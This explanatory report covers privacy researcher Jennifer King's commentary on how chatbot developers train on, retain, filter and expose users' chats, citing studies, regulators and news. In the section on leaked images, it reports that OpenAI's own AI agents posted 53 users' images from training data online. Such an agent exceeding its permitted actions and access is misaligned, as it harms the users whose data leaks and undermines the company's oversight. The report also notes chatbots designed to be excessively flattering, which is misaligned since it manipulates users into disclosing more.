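# Jennifer King's public commentary on generative AI products and personal data

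## Who is Jennifer King, and which AI products has she commented on?

Jennifer King is an information scientist who studies privacy. She is the Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and journalists often ask her what companies do with the things people tell generative AI products. These products learn patterns from a very large set of examples, called training data, and use those patterns to produce text or images. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text from existing text. About half of American adults have used an AI tool, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center study cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). People ask chatbots about health, money, work and relationships,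 according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), so they may leave a more intimate record than they would with a search engine.

### Career and research

Before becoming a privacy researcher, King worked in security and product management at internet companies including Yahoo!, according to Stanford HAI's *Jennifer King*, and then earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. She finished the doctorate in 2018, according to Stanford University's *Jennifer King*. Her dissertation, "Privacy, Disclosure, and Social Exchange Theory", was runner-up for the 2019 dissertation award of the I-Schools Organization, a body of information schools, according to Stanford CIS's *Jen King*. Social exchange theory treats social dealings as exchanges of costs and benefits. From 2018 to 2020 she was Director of Consumer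 Privacy at the Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford Law School, before moving to HAI. She has also sat on two California state advisory boards, spoken at workshops of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection regulator) and testified before Congress.

Much of her research concerns consent. American companies have long relied on "notice and consent," in which a company publishes a privacy policy and treats continued use of its service as agreement. King has worked with the World Economic Forum on alternatives. She also studies dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, and taught a Stanford course on them in the 2024–25 academic year.

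This background helps explain why reporters ask her what a setting does, what happens to people who never touch it, and why anyone confides in a chatbot at all. Since autumn 2025 they have also asked about *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a study she led of six US developers' privacy policies. King, Klyman and colleagues based the study mainly on California law. King works from outside the companies, and when Healthcare Brew asked her for *How safe are chatbots for health data?* how reliably developers strip personal details from chats, she described the answer as "best-guess, because we have no access to internal data".

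### How a chat can become training data

A chatbot app sends the user's message almost immediately to a data centre or other company server, which processes it and returns a reply, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a reprint of a Washington Post article by Miriam Waldvogel. If the user has signed in, the company also stores the conversation so that the user can find it later on a phone or computer. OpenAI keeps chats on personal accounts until the user deletes them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they erase deleted conversations from their servers within 30 days in most cases. Apple's own AI features instead process what they can on the device and send heavier requests to a server system that Apple says uses the data only to fulfil the request.

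A company can store a chat without training on it. Training on chats means using people's conversations with a chatbot to build or improve later models. Whether this happens depends heavily on the default, the setting that applies when a user does nothing. An opt-out rule lets the company use the data unless the user refuses, while an opt-in rule requires the user to agree first. Anthropic adopted an opt-out rule for Claude in September 2025, and in July 2026 Google said that it would train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, with an opt-out. In Yildirim's *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (2026), Lorrie Cranor, who directs the security and privacy institute at Carnegie Mellon University, said that, as a rule of thumb, people should assume that the company trains on their data unless they have a licence with explicit guardrails,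 such as one through an employer.

Cranor's exception depends on the difference between consumer and enterprise accounts. Individuals use consumer accounts under the company's standard terms, while organisations buy enterprise accounts under contracts with separate data rules. Many employers have contracts that bar OpenAI and Anthropic from training on what their staff type. The chats are not private from the employer, however, and Anthropic gives some administrators tools for viewing them. Consumers can get some protection by using a temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat. The service leaves it out of the user's history and deletes it after a set period. OpenAI deletes these chats within 30 days, though it may keep them longer if it has banned the account or if the law requires it.

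Before training a model, a developer may try to remove personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers, from the data. The model may memorize anything left in, storing passages that it may later reproduce for someone else.

An inference is a conclusion a system draws about a user that the user did not state. Yildirim's example comes from a study of ChatGPT histories that 80 users donated to researchers. One user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded in its memory that the user liked Nirvana, which the user had never said. ChatGPT's memory stores information about an individual user and shapes later replies. In 96% of the cases the researchers studied, ChatGPT created or updated a memory without an explicit request. Such a profile can build up even if nobody trains a model on the chats.

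The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives California residents rights over personal data that companies hold. The US federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects health data held by care providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not what a person types into a general-purpose chatbot.

### Her starting position in March 2024

Stanford HAI interviewed King on 18 March 2024 about a white paper she had written with Caroline Meinhardt, the institute's policy research manager. HAI's *Privacy in an AI Era* (2024) is now dated and hardly mentions training on chats. King's main worry then was web scraping, the automated bulk copying of material from websites. She thought AI posed many of the privacy risks familiar from decades of commercial data collection, but on a larger scale and with "even less control" for the people concerned. A model trained on scraped pages might memorize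 facts about someone's family and friends, which a fraudster could use for spear-phishing, deception aimed at one particular person.

King was also concerned that companies train AI systems on material such as résumés and photographs that people shared for other purposes, often without their knowledge or consent. She saw this as a civil rights problem and gave two examples: a hiring tool that Amazon built and then found to be biased against women, and facial recognition systems whose errors had led police to falsely arrest black men. Both are better evidence for biased training data than for her point about reuse, since a hiring tool could be just as biased if every applicant had agreed to the use of their résumé.

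King treated scraping and reuse as parts of what she called the data supply chain. Personal information goes in with the training data and may come out again, either because the model has memorized someone's PII or because the system infers something from scattered facts that nobody had connected before. The public had to rely on companies to clean the data or block such output, which she found unacceptable.

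King had already argued that opt-out collection survived because the industry had persuaded the Federal Trade Commission, some 20 years earlier, that an opt-in rule would mean no commercial internet. She thought companies no longer needed that excuse. As evidence that defaults matter, she cited Apple's iPhones, which since 2021 have prompted users to allow or refuse tracking by each new app across other apps and websites. She said marketing industry reports put refusals at 80% to 90%. Those figures cover app tracking, and refusals of training on chats could be higher or lower. She also did not expect much from rights that people must exercise one company at a time. Even in California, she said, "most of us don't even know what rights we do have".

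By October 2025, King's emphasis had shifted to users' conversations with chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, which Stanford University (2025) also ran, quotes her answering "Absolutely yes" to the question of whether users of chat systems should worry about their privacy, and she named ChatGPT and Gemini. She has also continued to discuss scraping. In 2026 she told Healthcare Brew that it was still going on but that the market was changing, as new companies that both scrape data and act as data brokers (firms that collect and sell personal data) began assembling specialised data sets for model developers.

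### The record of her commentary

King's views reach the public through direct quotes, reporters' paraphrases and HAI's summaries of her media appearances. Her interview on *Good Morning America*, which ABC broadcast on 21 September 2026, led to all three. ABC News quoted her as saying that once companies use data for training, "we don't really know, kind of, what they're doing with it". The same article paraphrases her safety tips in a list. One is to use temporary chats, because companies "may use less of" them for training, and a reader cannot tell whether that "may" is King's or ABC's. HAI's summary adds that she spoke about changing law and about how the conversational nature of chatbots encourages people to disclose things. ABC's article attributes neither point to her, so HAI presumably took them from the broadcast.

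Direct quotations are the best of these, although editors cut them. Healthcare Brew lightly edited its interview, and the Washington Post's quotation from King has a gap in the middle. A paraphrase is reliable for the subject she raised, but much less so for how strongly she put it. HAI's summaries are short and mainly useful for dates and outlets. Some include a quotation, and this report relies on those quotations for two 2026 appearances, in ZDNET, a technology news site, and *Scientific American*. They give her words without the reporter's question or the surrounding article. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, her written testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, avoids these problems because she wrote it herself.

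| Date | Outlet | Product | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2024 | Stanford HAI | AI systems in general | Scraping, reuse of posted data, defaults | Interview |
| October 2025 | Stanford HAI | ChatGPT, Gemini | Training on sensitive chats | Quotation |
| 18 November 2025 | House subcommittee, via Stanford HAI | Chatbots in general | Privacy and users' well-being | Written testimony |
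| 25 March 2026 | ZDNET, via Stanford HAI | AI chatbots in general | Losing control of where information goes | Quotation in a summary |
| 2026, no exact date | Healthcare Brew | ChatGPT, health chatbots, Epic | Health data | Edited interview |
| 31 August 2026 | Washington Post, via Daily Herald | Chatbots in general | Whether any chat is fully private | Quotation |
| 21 September 2026 | ABC News | Chatbots in general | Secrecy about training; precautions | Quotation and paraphrase |
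| 13 October 2026 | *Scientific American*, via Stanford HAI | AI systems in general | Inferences that users never hear about | Quotation in a summary |

ABC News and the Washington Post wrote about ChatGPT and Claude, but King's quotes in those articles concern chatbots in general, so they are not findings about OpenAI or Anthropic. She was more specific with Healthcare Brew. She said Microsoft had been the most concrete about trying to strip out personally identifiable information, and that OpenAI had released a tool that does some version of this, though she could not tell whether OpenAI used it on its own data. Anthropic came up only as an example of a company that does not put enterprise customers' data into general training.

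In the same interview she discussed Epic, which supplies medical records systems. She said Epic was training its own language model on patient records, and she thought it was doing so "broadly across their whole record set", but she had not yet been able to look into whether patients had consented. She added that Epic sells data, citing a colleague in medical research at Stanford whose team had just bought anonymised patient records from the company. King presented both claims as leads she was still following up.

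Some of her other public work touches on AI but not on a particular product. She discussed privacy "in a world of AI" with the technology reporter Taylor Lorenz on the podcast *The Intersect*, according to Stanford CIS's *Search, swipe, sleep*. In August 2026 she published a brief with Ella Genasci Smith and Victor Wu on conflicts of interest in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Reporters also ask her about data brokers, airport facial recognition and the genetic testing company 23andMe.

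None of the quotations above is about AI features inside other products, such as Meta AI, Gemini in Gmail, Microsoft's Copilot, or those in LinkedIn, smart glasses and AI browsers. HAI's notices of King's appearances from March 2025 to October 2026 don't mention these products either. King discussed how Microsoft handles data for training, but she did not name Copilot. HAI's list is incomplete (it omits the Healthcare Brew interview), so she may well have discussed these products elsewhere.

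## What does King say happens to chats used for training?

In October 2025 King told Stanford HAI that sensitive information shared with ChatGPT, Gemini or another leading chatbot "may be collected and used for training", even when it is in a separate file the user uploaded. She was drawing on a study she had led of privacy policies, which describe what companies permit themselves to do. Whether a company trains on a particular chat, and whether a model later repeats what someone typed, depend on how the company picks and cleans its training data, which outsiders know far less about.

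### The 2025 study of privacy policies

King and colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and by some estimates they have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies they found through its sign-up screens and settings. They collected 28 documents in total, six of them from OpenAI.

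The researchers asked whether companies train on chats, what personal data companies use for training and where it comes from, and what choice users have. To compare companies, they labelled relevant passages in the documents by hand, sorting them by topic, and checked one another's work. They based the labels on the data protection principles in the CCPA, California's privacy law, and on parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They added labels for practices that neither law captures, such as the use of training data.

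Their main finding is that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The companies differ on other points. Where the paper's text conflicts with its summary tables, both versions appear below.

| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Human review for training | Trains on uploaded documents | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
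| Amazon, Nova | Prose: yes. Tables: not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | Prose: may do so. Tables: not specified | Prose: accounts from 13. Tables: no accounts |
| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | No | Not specified | Not specified | No accounts, but no age check |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | Prose: no clear route. Tables: yes | No | Yes | Yes | Trains on ages 13–18 only if they opt in |
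| Meta, Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | Yes | Not specified | Tables: yes. Prose: not mentioned | Accounts from 13, probably trains on them |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified | No | Accounts, but no training |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prose: may do so. Tables: not specified | Accounts from 13, probably trains on them |

The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written privacy policies do not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in the Nova interface, where Amazon tells users it may review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The notice is decent evidence that Amazon reserves the right to train on chats, but not that it does.

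The disagreement about Google matters more to users because it concerns whether they can opt out. In her November 2025 testimony to Congress, published by Stanford HAI, King said that at least two developers did not appear to let customers opt out. The paper identifies no clear opt-out for Amazon or Meta in its prose or tables.

King's remark about uploaded files is right for Gemini, and probably for ChatGPT. In July 2026 ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, summarised OpenAI's policy as allowing training on prompts and uploaded files unless the user opts out. Her remark does not apply to Microsoft, which told users it did not train on the contents of uploaded files.

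King and colleagues found that every company seemed to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no general time limit. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but it kept chats that a human had reviewed for three years, after disconnecting them from the user's account. Google also warned users not to type anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. The researchers worried that long retention makes chats a target for hackers and gives the company a detailed record of a person's life.

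King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training. Google is the clearest case, though it said it trained on teenagers' data only with their agreement. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers reasoned that a company that admits teenagers and has no separate rule for them probably treats their chats like everyone else's. This inference is plausible, but it relies on the companies not having said otherwise, and the tables contradict its premise for Amazon. The researchers objected even to Google's opt-in, since children cannot legally consent.

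King and her colleagues found that companies typically excluded enterprise users' data from training, and that OpenAI used organisations' data only if they opted in. The researchers called this a two-tiered system because consumers had to find and change a setting to get the same protection, if one existed. King told Healthcare Brew in 2026 that in healthcare, a company would also have to take HIPAA into account before using patient data for general training.

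The study also covers training data from outside chatbots. Microsoft said it trained AI on data from Bing, MSN and users' interactions with its ads, and Meta said it used posts, photos and captions but not private messages. King and colleagues found it hard to tell whether using one product, such as Google Docs, produced training data for another, such as Gemini.

### Anthropic's change of terms

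Until September 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the six that trained on a user's chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would switch to an opt-out rule for chats with Claude, and King and colleagues updated their paper before publication. One footnote mistakenly describes the switch as a move to opt-in, but the rest of the paper is clear. HAI's article on the study called the change "quiet". The word is HAI's, not King's, and is debatable because Anthropic had announced the change a month earlier.

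The switch also affected storage. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. King and colleagues expect most people not to opt out, because users rarely change defaults, especially when they cannot see the effect on screen.

Companies present training on chats as a benefit to users. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", and Microsoft argued that a wider range of conversations helps Copilot serve more languages, regions and cultures. King and colleagues thought OpenAI's label used guilt to discourage people from opting out, and they complained that the companies described the gains but not the risks. The gains may still be real. Canadian regulators who examined OpenAI later accepted that training on chats improves a model's answers.

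The central finding still held in September 2026 for the three best-known chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ABC News reported that the companies behind them say they train on users' conversations and offer settings to turn some features off. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots train on consumers' chats by default. The more detailed results for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft date from May 2025, and King and colleagues warned that such policies change often.

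### What companies remove before training

King and colleagues compared how the six companies described their conduct in their privacy policies, but they could not see which chats went into training or what anyone had removed first. King also said on *Good Morning America* in September 2026 that outsiders do not know "what data they're removing, how they're trying to clean it in advance".

Accounts of the study differ on how many companies say they remove identifying details. According to HAI's article, "some, but not all" do, whereas King told Congress that only one did so explicitly. The accounts differ because, according to the paper, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all suggested that they might de-identify personal data, but only Microsoft said what it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and device identifiers. Amazon, Google and Meta made no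 such commitment.

King told Healthcare Brew that this kind of cleaning has limits. Phone numbers and Social Security numbers, which she called the "low-hanging fruit", follow fixed formats, so a program can find and delete them. Her harder example was a user who tells ChatGPT about a breast cancer diagnosis and asks for more information. A developer could search for "breast cancer" and then delete the term or leave out the whole conversation. But a keyword filter would also catch a student's essay about breast cancer, and it would miss a patient who described her lump and chemotherapy without naming the disease. King compared this with attempts to detect self-harm in chats, where systems refer some users to help they do not need and may miss others who need it.

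The example raises two problems, whether a chat contains something sensitive and whether anyone could tell whose chat it is. A diagnosis with no name attached may do little harm, but King and colleagues noted that a chat may still identify someone after a company has removed the obvious identifiers, and that context can make a sensitive fact more revealing. A user who explains that they caught HIV from injecting drugs discloses much more than one who mentions only that they have it.

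*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes OpenAI's methods in more detail. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada carried out the investigation with regulators from Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The regulators interviewed OpenAI employees and tested the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT as users. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, so the account of its internal methods comes largely from OpenAI.

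OpenAI told the regulators that it used only a small subset of chats for these models. It used them for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers refine a model's answers, but not for the first stage, in which the model learns from trillions of words of mostly public text. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI separated the chats from users' accounts and used another company's filter to remove personal identifiers. It also told its human trainers to leave out anything that could be personal information. The regulators found that the filter removed only some of what Canadian law counts as personal information, and that sensitive material such as opinions could get through.

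OpenAI has since replaced that filter with its own. The new tool uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, and it masks details such as names and phone numbers. OpenAI reported that the tool found 98–99% of the personal details in a public benchmark, with a false positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI had first fine-tuned the tool on a small part of that benchmark, so it could perform worse on real chats. Even at 99%, the tool would miss 10,000 of every million personal details. OpenAI also tested the tool on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts and said the results largely matched human judgment.

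OpenAI said that where a text contains someone's opinions or characteristics, the tool can remove the identifiers that link them to that person. In King's harder example, the sentence about breast cancer could therefore stay in the training data without the user's name. That addresses part of King's worry, but it would help less if the user had also mentioned a small town, an unusual job and the date of her operation.

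The investigation also partly answers a question King had left open, whether OpenAI uses its publicly released filtering tool on its own data. OpenAI told the regulators that it had used its new filter, which is probably the same tool or a version of it, throughout the training of its current models. According to the investigation, OpenAI had also filtered chats for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet King and colleagues found no statement about such filtering in its 2025 policies. This strengthens King's complaint about transparency, but it also means that "not specified" in the study should not be read as "not done".

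All four regulators accepted that the benefits of training on chats were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). But three found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, and Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI should not have trained on chats by default. These findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has retired.

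### Memorization

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models do not store copies of their training data. A model can still memorize a passage well enough to reproduce it word for word.

King told Congress that researchers had so far shown memorization only for text scraped from the internet, so the danger for chats was an extrapolation when she testified. It is a reasonable one, since developers train the same models on both kinds of text. She argued that the stakes are higher for chats because people reveal more of their psychological state in them than they usually post online. OpenAI says it uses only a small, filtered share of its chats, so the likelihood that a model will repeat a particular user's conversation could be very low,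 and King did not estimate it. She told Healthcare Brew that the risk arises if companies do not treat the data appropriately.

Developers also try to stop models from repeating what they have memorized. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to disclose personal data the model may have picked up in training, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information. King told Congress that blocking particular kinds of output, such as phone numbers or birthdates, can fail when a prompt is complex and works only for problems the developer has foreseen.

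A user who changes their mind later has limited options. OpenAI told the regulators that it cannot currently make a model unlearn specific personal information. If it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, it blocks the information from ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training. ConductAtlas notes that, under OpenAI's policy, a deletion request may not remove a chat from the training data if the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. King testified that removing personal data from very large training sets was difficult but "theoretically not impossible". Removing the data would help with the next model but would not change a model that has already learned from it.

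King told Healthcare Brew that the "more troubling thing" than training may be how much people disclose to the companies, given how little outsiders know about what happens to that information there. Two reports in September 2026 gave some idea of what happens to it.

### Contractors and leaked images

On 14 September, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which included sensitive personal information. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before they read a chat, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Covering the story the same day in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*,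 Constantin (2026) pointed out that, under a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data is responsible for informing users.

King and colleagues had already found human review in OpenAI's and Google's policies in 2025, and they cited a Business Insider investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats. Cox reported the scale of OpenAI's programme and the company's admission that its filtering misses things. Anthropic also confirmed to Cox that it uses human review, which King and colleagues had marked "not specified" for the company. A person who works with the prompts doubted that users know about any of this. In May, OpenAI had promised the Canadian regulators a blog post telling people that it may review their chats.

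On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from users who had not opted out of training. The agents apparently found them in OpenAI's own training data, Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*. OpenAI would not tell reporters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated (see also The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*). It said it had got most of them taken down and was working on the rest.

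OpenAI disclosed the leak itself, so there is little reason to doubt the basic facts. They show that OpenAI does put users' uploaded images into its training data. King and colleagues could establish only that the company said it might. The agents copied stored files, so the leak is not evidence of memorization, in which a model reproduces an image or a passage from what it learned in training. The leak is closer to the data breach that King and colleagues had warned about, except that the company's own software caused it.

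Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI said it had stripped account details from the images, then run a version of its Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that data cleaned in this way may still contain personal details. OpenAI also said it could not link the images back to accounts after the cleaning, so it presumably cannot tell the affected users that their pictures were among the 53 leaked.

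## What else does King say companies and others can learn from a chat?

King told Congress in November 2025 that people confide in chatbots partly because of how companies design them. In her written testimony, which Stanford HAI published, she said that chatbots mimic human conversation and are designed to be "excessively flattering and agreeable". She traced this to a business model, inherited from social media, of keeping people engaged for commercial gain. A chatbot will also keep talking for as long as the user wants, so the company can keep collecting data. King thought the most extreme disclosures might come from people who want mental health advice or have grown attached to a chatbot, but someone with an everyday question may also reveal a lot about their health without meaning to. She expected AI agents to add to the incentives to collect data, since even booking a flight requires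 a lot of personal information.

King has better evidence that people disclose a lot to chatbots than that the chatbots' design is the reason. She cites a commentary on AI companies' race for engagement and two news reports about ChatGPT and Meta AI chats that became public. Those chats can show what people type, but not whether flattery led them to type it. People may give details just to get a better answer. Whatever the reason, a chat can reveal more than a search log because it includes the background to a question and the exchange that follows, as the defence lawyer Michael Price told Waldvogel and De Vynck for *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (2026).

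### From a recipe to an insurer

In October 2025, Stanford HAI illustrated King's concern with a user who asks a chatbot for low-sugar or heart-friendly dinner recipes. HAI wrote that the chatbot draws an inference from this request, and the company's algorithm classifies the user as a "health-vulnerable individual". King says this classification then "drips its way through the developer's ecosystem". The user starts seeing ads for medications, she says, and an insurance company could easily end up with the information.

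| Step | Whose words | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system infers something about the user's health | HAI | Documented for inferences in general |
| The company puts the user in a health category | HAI | Projection |
| The category spreads through the company's other products | King | Partly documented: some companies combine chats with other data |
| The user sees ads for medications | King | Projection, though ChatGPT now has ads |
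| An insurer obtains the information | King | Projection |

The first step is the best supported. ChatGPT's memory has recorded preferences that users never stated, as in the Nirvana example. Casual questions can also reveal people's intentions, travel, opinions and personal circumstances, according to the University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026). The inference may still be wrong. Someone who asks for heart-friendly recipes may be cooking for a parent, and would then be given a health label that applies to the parent.

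HAI says that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon routinely merge chats with information from their other products, such as searches, purchases and social media activity. A health category could therefore reach an advertising system, but HAI gives no example of this happening.

King's testimony includes precedents from health apps. The Federal Trade Commission took action against BetterHelp, GoodRx and Flo Health for disclosing users' health data without authorisation, and BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million. These cases make the advertising step more plausible. They give much less support to the last step, because the recipients were advertisers and technology companies such as Facebook and Google, not insurers. King said only that it was "easy to see how" an insurer could get the information.

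### Advertising in chatbots

King also testified that Microsoft and Google were already considering how to use chatbot data in their advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic were then pledging not to profile consumers from their chats, but she expected every developer to consider putting paid ads in chats and making money from what customers disclosed.

Two months later, in January 2026, OpenAI announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT, according to a timeline in R&D World. It then ran a pilot with the advertising company Criteo among free users in the United States, according to a Reuters report cited by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. Anthropic publicly took the opposite position and bought a Super Bowl commercial in February that mocked ChatGPT's ads. King was soon proved right about OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial doesn't prove her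 wrong, because she predicted only that developers would "consider" advertising, which Anthropic may have done before rejecting it.

Whether developers now make money from the disclosures themselves is harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not share conversations with third-party advertisers or sell them data, according to the Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. That promise does not rule out the medication ads in King's example, because a company could choose ads based on what a user types without showing the advertiser the chat. The promise is more relevant to the insurer, which would have to receive information from the company.

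### Trackers on chatbot websites

King's recipe example is about how a developer uses a chat within its own business. Outside companies can also learn about a chat directly through trackers, which are pieces of code that a website loads from companies such as Google or Meta to measure visits or target ads. King touched on this when she told Healthcare Brew that the old concerns about "third-party access to your data" on the internet and social media still apply to chatbots.

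The largest study of the problem is *Penny for Your Prompts*, by Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026). In May 2026 they audited the websites of 42 chatbot platforms, 25 general-purpose and 17 specialised in health, law or education. They created accounts, accepted any cookie requests and kept the default settings. On the general-purpose platforms they asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and then moved between the two chats. On the specialised platforms they asked more sensitive questions, for example about anxiety or immigration status. They recorded everything the browser sent out and searched it for the prompts, the titles the platforms gave the chats, and the account's email address.

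| | General-purpose | Specialised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms audited | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Sent chat titles to trackers | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Sent prompts word for word | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Sent titles and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

A chat's title can be revealing because the platform generates it to summarize what the user asked. Most of the platforms treat each chat as a separate page and use the summary as the page's title. Trackers routinely read page titles. On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but on a chatbot's website the same code collects the subject of a private conversation.

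Bekos and colleagues repeated the test on nine general-purpose platforms, using a modified browser that logged each script's actions, to see what triggered the leaks. All nine leaked the chat's title when the user reopened an earlier chat, and six leaked the title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. You.com put the whole prompt into the page's web address, where Google's advertising code could read it. On two other sites, a Microsoft tool that records how people use a page captured the prompt from the text box.

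Some of the leaks were serious. One health chatbot passed on a message that began "I've been feeling really anxious", and AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the chat's title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in a single request. Some platforms scrambled the email address before sending it, but a company that already has the address can often still match it. The researchers could see what left the browser but not what Google, Meta or anyone else did with it. They also did not test paid accounts, mobile apps or what happens when a user refuses cookies.

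The best-known chatbots did better than the totals suggest. ChatGPT sent chat titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, but both ChatGPT and Grok removed their trackers before the researchers submitted their paper. Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI were also audited, and none was among the 21 platforms that leaked data. However, the researchers did not count data that a platform sent to its own parent company. The audit therefore did not measure what Google learns from Gemini chats, which is the kind of profiling King was worried about.

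Several of the platforms that leaked data said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues suggest the platforms may not fully understand what the trackers collect. If so, King would miss these leaks by reading privacy policies, because the companies could not disclose data collection they did not know about.

Oliveira and colleagues found similar results with nine prominent services. All nine used at least one advertising or tracking service, and 44 outside organisations were involved in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material such as chat titles, prompts, web addresses or screenshots. Some services gave chats permanent links without access controls, so a tracker with the link could read the whole conversation. Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies,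 so users in the larger audit, who accepted everything, may have been more exposed than people who refuse.

### Courts, police and employers

In August 2026 King told the Washington Post that people "can't be sure that it'll be totally private" when they talk to a chatbot, unless they use a temporary chat in a browser that isn't tracking them. The tracker studies support her point about the browser. The Post's own reporting mostly covered other ways people lose control of their chats.

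Its reporters found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs. That is very few for products with so many users, but Waldvogel and De Vynck point out that police and litigants do not have to present in court everything they obtain. In many cases the logs came from the user's own device. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars let the police search his phone, and they found he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. In a lawsuit against four social media companies, defence lawyers put a teenager's intimate chats into the public record.

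Users also cannot count on legal privilege, which protects what clients tell their lawyers. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had asked Claude about possible defence strategies. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could read those chats, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it.

The authorities can also get chats from the companies. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. It also scans chats for signs of danger, has staff review what the software flags, and tells the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. In one case, a Florida man pleaded guilty after OpenAI alerted the FBI to his threats against a former girlfriend. OpenAI does not say how often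 it makes such reports. Anthropic says it may disclose limited information to prevent serious harm, and both companies comply with valid subpoenas, according to the Daily Herald.

Employers may be able to see chats on the accounts they provide. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some enterprise customers choose to have no chats retained, a protection consumers can't get.

King's exception for temporary chats is only partly right. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, so it should help against the most common route in the Post's cases, someone looking through a phone. It protects less against the company, which must still read a question to answer it. Until OpenAI deletes the chat, which can take 30 days or sometimes longer, a court could demand it. King may not have meant that temporary chats can be relied on to be private. She said only that chats without these protections can't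 be, and the Post cut part of her sentence.

### Scientists' unpublished ideas

According to Stanford HAI, *Scientific American* quoted King on 13 October 2026 as saying that AI systems "infer things about you without telling you". The study of donated ChatGPT histories offers some support, since ChatGPT nearly always saved memories without an explicit request. The article's headline, "Scientists Wonder: Is My AI Stealing My Ideas?", suggests a different concern, and King does not address in the quoted sentence whether a company might learn about a user's unpublished work.

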